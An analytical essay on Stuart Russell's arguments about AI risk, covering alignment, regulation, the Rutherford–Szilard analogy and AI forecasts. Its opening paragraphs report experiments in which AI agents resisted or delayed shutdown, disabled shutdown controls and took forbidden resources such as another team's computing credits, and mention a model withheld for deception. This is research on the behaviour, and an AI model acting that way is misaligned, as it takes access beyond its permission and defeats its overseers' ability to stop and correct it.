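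Later experiments were designed to avoid this ambiguity. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office tasks with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The shortcuts included taking another team's computing credits and disabling the controls that were about to shut down the model's machine. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Telling a model that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. That increase is what one would expect from Russell's argument, although the behaviour was rare overall.

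In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, and gave each model a way to check that a request really came from its operator. In 63,000 tests on seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in conversations with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Kimi K3, for example, put off a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

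In most of the failures on the first two sets of tasks, the models kept working, which is far from sabotage. More obedience isn't always better, either. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of requests on the command-line tasks when it had no way to check them, up from none. But when Biyani and colleagues hid a request in a file, where an attacker might have put it, Fable 5 stopped in only one of 32 cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26.

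These models differ from the machine Russell described. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model. It learns from text and then from the grader's scores, which shape its behaviour without necessarily becoming a goal. Its choices also vary so much with the wording and the setting that no single ranking of outcomes describes them well. A strict maximiser would resist shutdown whenever resisting raised its expected utility, whereas these models usually stop. But they are harder to deal with in one respect, because the designers of Russell's machine could read its objective and look for mistakes, while Højmark and colleagues had to plant false beliefs in o3 to find out what it was following.

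### "Provably aligned with human values"

Russell proposes changing the goal of AI research. The mainstream goal, on which people were spending billions a year, was to build systems that make better decisions, whatever their utility function. He wants researchers to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" instead. He thinks that even relatively unintelligent systems that work among people will need some alignment anyway, for practical reasons. He is hopeful, provided the field treats alignment as an intrinsic part of AI, much as fusion researchers treat containment as an intrinsic part of their work.

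The comparison is right about where the work belongs but too optimistic about incentives. A fusion reactor that can't contain its fuel doesn't produce power, so nobody can make progress by neglecting containment. But an AI system with a slightly wrong objective can work well enough to sell, and the factory in the example looks better and better to its owners until the air becomes unbreathable.

Some of the essay's first readers worried about the word "provably." On an internet forum where people had long discussed AI risk, one objected that human beings are not provably aligned with each other, and that "human being" is no more mathematically defined than baldness. Machines can't match everyone's values if those values conflict. Another reader answered that a machine could still serve some combination of those values reasonably well.

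Others doubted that people have utility functions. One asked what function could describe an addict who phones a dealer knowing that the drug will make the next day worse. One can always invent a function afterwards that gives the highest number to whatever the addict did, but a machine could learn nothing from it about what would be good for the addict. A third reader wondered why a machine couldn't just follow a rule against doing things to people or their property without permission. The reply was that every action affects somebody. Even thinking uses electricity, which slightly affects the power industry and therefore everyone who depends on it.

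A proof is about a mathematical model, and it protects people only if the model fits the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction improves matters, but only for a machine that meets their conditions. Engineers can use the result to decide what conditions to aim for, though it is much weaker than a proof that a particular machine shares human values.

Russell has since answered the question of whose values a machine should have. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels referred to his earlier essay, which argued that people will never agree on one conception of the good life. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field wanted to install one. By "values" he means preferences about anything "from pizza to paradise", and he wants to avoid putting them into the machine because getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He thinks a machine should instead learn to predict which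 life each person would prefer, and treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. It could keep a separate model for each of the world's billions of people. When their preferences conflict, he says, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether a machine, the UN or God.

This answers the charge that Russell wants to impose his own values, but most of the moral disagreement is about the trade-offs. His simple example is a machine that adds up everyone's utility, and he says that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief in killing them. Adding up utility doesn't guarantee that result, because enough people could hold the belief strongly enough to outweigh the one person's life.

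By October 2026 Russell had turned against the word "alignment". OpenAI had just scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview reported in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it, because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that anyone could align a system once and then leave it to run on its own. This is a considerable retreat from "provably aligned", at least as most readers would have understood it in 2014.

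### Reception, and a change of mind about regulation

Despite their doubts about the proof, the forum's readers were delighted with the essay. The person who posted it there called it an extraordinarily good introduction, and several readers were struck that such a respectable researcher held something close to MIRI's view. Some wondered whether MIRI had persuaded him. Others pointed out that the third edition of Russell's textbook already discussed the intelligence explosion and cited Omohundro and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. A year later, *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) listed Russell among MIRI's advisers.

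Scott Alexander put Russell first in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list he published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2015. He was replying to journalists who had written that real AI researchers did not share the fears of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. Alexander quoted a different contribution to Edge, in which Russell had repeated the argument from Omohundro and Bostrom. He also thought the two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with the sceptics' frequent claims that human-level AI was nowhere near and that only an idiot would demand a ban on AI research.

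Russell had taken much the same position in the Edge essay, writing that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research and that such regulation seemed "both infeasible and misdirected" given the potential benefits of AI. In 2023 he and more than a thousand others signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He explained in the World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development* that regulation needed time to catch up and that the letter did not ask for a ban on AI research. That July he testified to Congress about AI oversight. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he warned that the race between tech companies risked human extinction.

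Russell went furthest on 22 October 2025, when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. As quoted by Asia Times, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, published that month's newsletter. According to The Decoder, Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

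That reading is generous. The statement does allow the prohibition to end, but it still calls it a "prohibition", and one condition for ending it, public support, is not a safety measure. Russell could fairly say that his 2014 remark was about basic research, and that companies building superintelligence are doing something else. But the two are hard to separate in a field where companies do much of the research, and a prohibition would stop some of the work whose regulation he once considered misdirected.

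## The Rutherford and Szilard analogy: can experts rule a breakthrough out?

The "moonshine" in the title of Russell's Edge essay comes from Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. The next day, as Russell tells it, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a road by Russell Square in London when he thought of a way to do it, using a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Brooks had suggested centuries, but Russell concludes that the "miracle of understanding", a phrase he borrowed from Myhrvold, can come within hours of an authority calling something impossible.

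Russell retells the story in *Human Compatible*, with more detail and a bolder conclusion. In this version, Szilard, who had recently fled Nazi Germany, reads about Rutherford's speech in The Times at breakfast, goes for a walk and invents the nuclear chain reaction. Releasing nuclear energy goes from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than twenty-four hours. Russell concludes that betting against human inventiveness is foolish, especially when humanity's future depends on the bet. He compares AI researchers who deny that their field can reach its goals to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

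### What Rutherford said and what Szilard had

The two versions quote Rutherford differently. The Edge essay's wording, "merest moonshine", comes from a summary of the speech in the journal *Nature* five days later. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, prints it alongside the report in The Times, where Rutherford's claim looks narrower than Russell suggests. Rutherford was discussing firing protons at atoms, as John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently done with their new accelerator. He granted that a reaction might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy "in this way". Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so most of the protons cause no reaction, and accelerating them all takes more energy than the few reactions release. He was right about that, and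 no power station works this way today.

Szilard proposed using neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel because they have no charge. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron, split and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, which would give off four neutrons, and so on. Eighty doublings would produce about 10<sup>24</sup> neutrons, enough to split every atom in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so nobody would have to spend energy firing particles at the nuclei.

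But Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this, and he looked for years without finding one. In December 1938, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits. On 3 March 1939, in New York, Szilard and Walter Zinn showed that uranium gives off spare neutrons when it splits. Russell opens the Edge essay with that evening, when Szilard went home convinced that the world was "headed for grief". The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum.

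| Event | Date | Time since Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea | 12 September 1933 | Less than a day |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | About 5 years 3 months |
| Evidence of spare neutrons | 3 March 1939 | Almost 5½ years |
| First working reactor | 2 December 1942 | Just over 9 years |

Russell's "hours" cover only the time until Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction. The idea was indispensable, but "essentially solved" is a large exaggeration, because five years later Szilard still hadn't found an element that would sustain the reaction. The date of the idea is also uncertain. It rests on Szilard's much later recollections and on the work of the historian Richard Rhodes, whom Russell cites. The Times printed its report on the morning of 12 September, so if that report prompted the idea, Szilard had it that day at the earliest, and possibly some time later.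 This barely weakens Russell's argument, since a gap of a few weeks would count against Rutherford's judgment almost as much as a few hours.

John Jenkin, a historian of science, questions whether Rutherford believed what he said. Backreaction reports Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release the energy, and deliberately played down the prospect to postpone a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes his fear that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. That fear doesn't prove that he was hiding anything, and his speech also makes sense as an honest remark about protons. But if Jenkin is right, Rutherford foresaw that the breakthrough was possible, and the lesson is that experts don't always say in public what they think, which is a different reason for not relying on their denials.

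### What one case can show

Rutherford's story refutes the rule that people can safely ignore a danger once a leading expert has confidently dismissed it, since one counterexample is enough. But it doesn't show how often such dismissals fail. Russell chose a dramatic failure, and many other dismissals have been correct, including physicists' dismissal of cold fusion in 1989 and every dismissal of a perpetual motion machine. To estimate a failure rate, one would have to collect dismissals without knowing how they turned out, and then count the failures.

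Experts also disagreed at the time. Russell told Edge in 2017 that the physicist Frederick Soddy had understood the risk and urged people to think about it in advance, and that H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. In 1933, people had to choose whether to believe Rutherford or Soddy. People who hear AI researchers contradict each other are in much the same position, and they can't tell from the story which researchers are right.

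AI researchers have more often erred by being too optimistic. Russell quotes Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky, who in 1967 expected the problem of creating AI to be largely solved within a generation. In his Robohub post, Brooks cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and the predictions tended strongly to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concludes that nobody knows. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it also undermines his own expert prediction of "centuries".

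A better reason to distrust claims of impossibility is that proving one requires excluding every way of doing something, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas a single way is enough to prove that it is possible. Szilard, for example, thought of using neutrons after Rutherford had ruled out protons. This reasoning gives some logic to Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), on *Human Compatible*, opens half-jokingly with that law.

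The analogy works well against some of Russell's other opponents. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell criticises a report in which a group of AI researchers called superhuman robots probably not "even possible". He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. According to Russell, Brooks has also said it is impossible for a program to be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it is causing people. But Brooks's "centuries" is a claim about time, and Szilard's walk is a good answer to that only if AI is one good idea away.

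In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly if it needed just one breakthrough like Szilard's, but he is fairly confident that it needs several, which gives people "some breathing space". Suppose, for illustration, that each breakthrough has a one in ten chance of happening each year. If AI needs only one, the chance of getting there within ten years is 65%. If it needs five, and people work on all of them at once and independently, the chance falls to 12%. The chance of getting there in the first year falls from 10% to one in 100,000. But the chance of having all five within fifty years is still 97%. Needing several breakthroughs is therefore a good reason not to expect superintelligence overnight, but it doesn't justify expecting centuries of delay. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell guessed that superintelligence would probably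 arrive in his children's lifetime, or within about eighty years.

*Human Compatible* also contains a more recent example of an expert ruling something out. Russell lists the breakthroughs still needed for human-level AI, including understanding language and building up knowledge as scientists do, and says that getting there is not a matter of more data and bigger computers. This claim has held up poorly for language, where much of the progress since 2019 has come from training larger models on more text. Russell's mistake would make a better cautionary tale for AI researchers than Rutherford's dismissal, because it comes from their own field and because Russell underestimated a method that worked, while Rutherford was right about the method he dismissed.

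### How small a possibility is enough?

Russell's standard in the Edge essay is a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster. Taken literally, this excludes almost nothing, because an infinitesimal is smaller than any ordinary positive number, so even one chance in a trillion would qualify. Whether this standard is too low depends on what the possibility is supposed to justify.

A precaution is worth taking, roughly, if it costs less than the loss from the disaster multiplied by the amount it reduces the disaster's probability. Suppose the loss equals one year of the world's output, about $100 trillion, and a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth up to $10 billion if the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, but only up to $10,000 if it is one in a billion. Extinction would be a far greater loss than a year's output, which raises both figures,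 but the programme's value still depends heavily on the probability.

In 2014 Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goals, which would take fairly little effort, so his case didn't require a breakthrough to be likely. He later gave a better argument than the Szilard story for starting early. Russell says that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas people dispute both when superintelligence will arrive and whether it will do harm.

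By 2025 Russell was asking for much more. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By that standard, he says, present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. These figures imply a risk of about one in a thousand, far lower than the 10% that the same article attributes to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

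The limit is extremely strict. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so Russell is asking for AI to be no more dangerous than asteroids of that size. Demanding strong evidence from companies that put everyone at risk is reasonable, but nobody could show that a new kind of machine met this limit, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be much greater than one in a billion. A regulator that adopted the limit would have to refuse permission until someone came close to proving the machine safe.

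### Szilard as a precedent

Szilard also tried to contain the danger he had foreseen. MIRI published a case study by the researcher Katja Grace on whether he succeeded and whether his example could help with AI. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises it, Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction would work, that a bomb based on one could be thousands of times as powerful as any that then existed, and that such weapons could matter in the conflict with Germany.

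His attempts to do something about it had mixed results. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how this would help, since a patent usually makes an idea more public. She concluded that Szilard may have wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but that the patent did neither. He later persuaded other physicists to withhold many sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers then started weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

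In 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that nuclear weapons were feasible. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Grace, however, found that the letter led to a government committee that does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Szilard's example therefore supports taking a danger seriously before anyone can demonstrate it, but it is discouraging about the chances of controlling that danger. A single refusal ended most of the secrecy, and if the letter to Roosevelt had a large effect, it helped create the weapon. In 1945 he opposed using the bomb on Japan, and the United States used it anyway. There is also reason to discount his foresight somewhat. The New York Review of Books says that he "invariably foresaw the worst, and was often proved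 right", and someone who always expects the worst will sometimes be right without being a good judge of when to worry.

### The forecasts since 2014

Brooks's "centuries" was an unusual forecast even in 2014. In his reply to the Edge discussion, published by MIRI, Muehlhauser quoted a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. Their median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, provided nothing massively disrupted scientific progress. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected it later than those medians, but they wanted people to start work early because they thought making AI safe would take several decades. Even Lanier thought humanlike machines were likely by about 2100, according to Utopia or Dystopia.

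The 2024 date passed without most people agreeing that human-level AI had arrived, but this is little evidence about the survey's accuracy, since the scientists had given it only a 10% chance. Boyle (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that Myhrvold was still counting miracles in March 2025, when he said that AI as intelligent as humans was three to five miracles away. He thought AI lacked the ability to create a new abstract concept, give it meaning and reason about it, and that this could happen "tomorrow" or take another ten years.

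AI then advanced very quickly in mathematics, a field that depends on abstract concepts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People can argue about whether either result involved a new concept in Myhrvold's sense. This is a weakness of counting miracles, because nobody has said how to recognise a miracle.

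The results changed some forecasts. Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate that Patel published on 27 November, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is still ten years earlier than the one the most-cited scientists gave in 2014, though theirs was for human-level AI, which is not quite the same as full automation.
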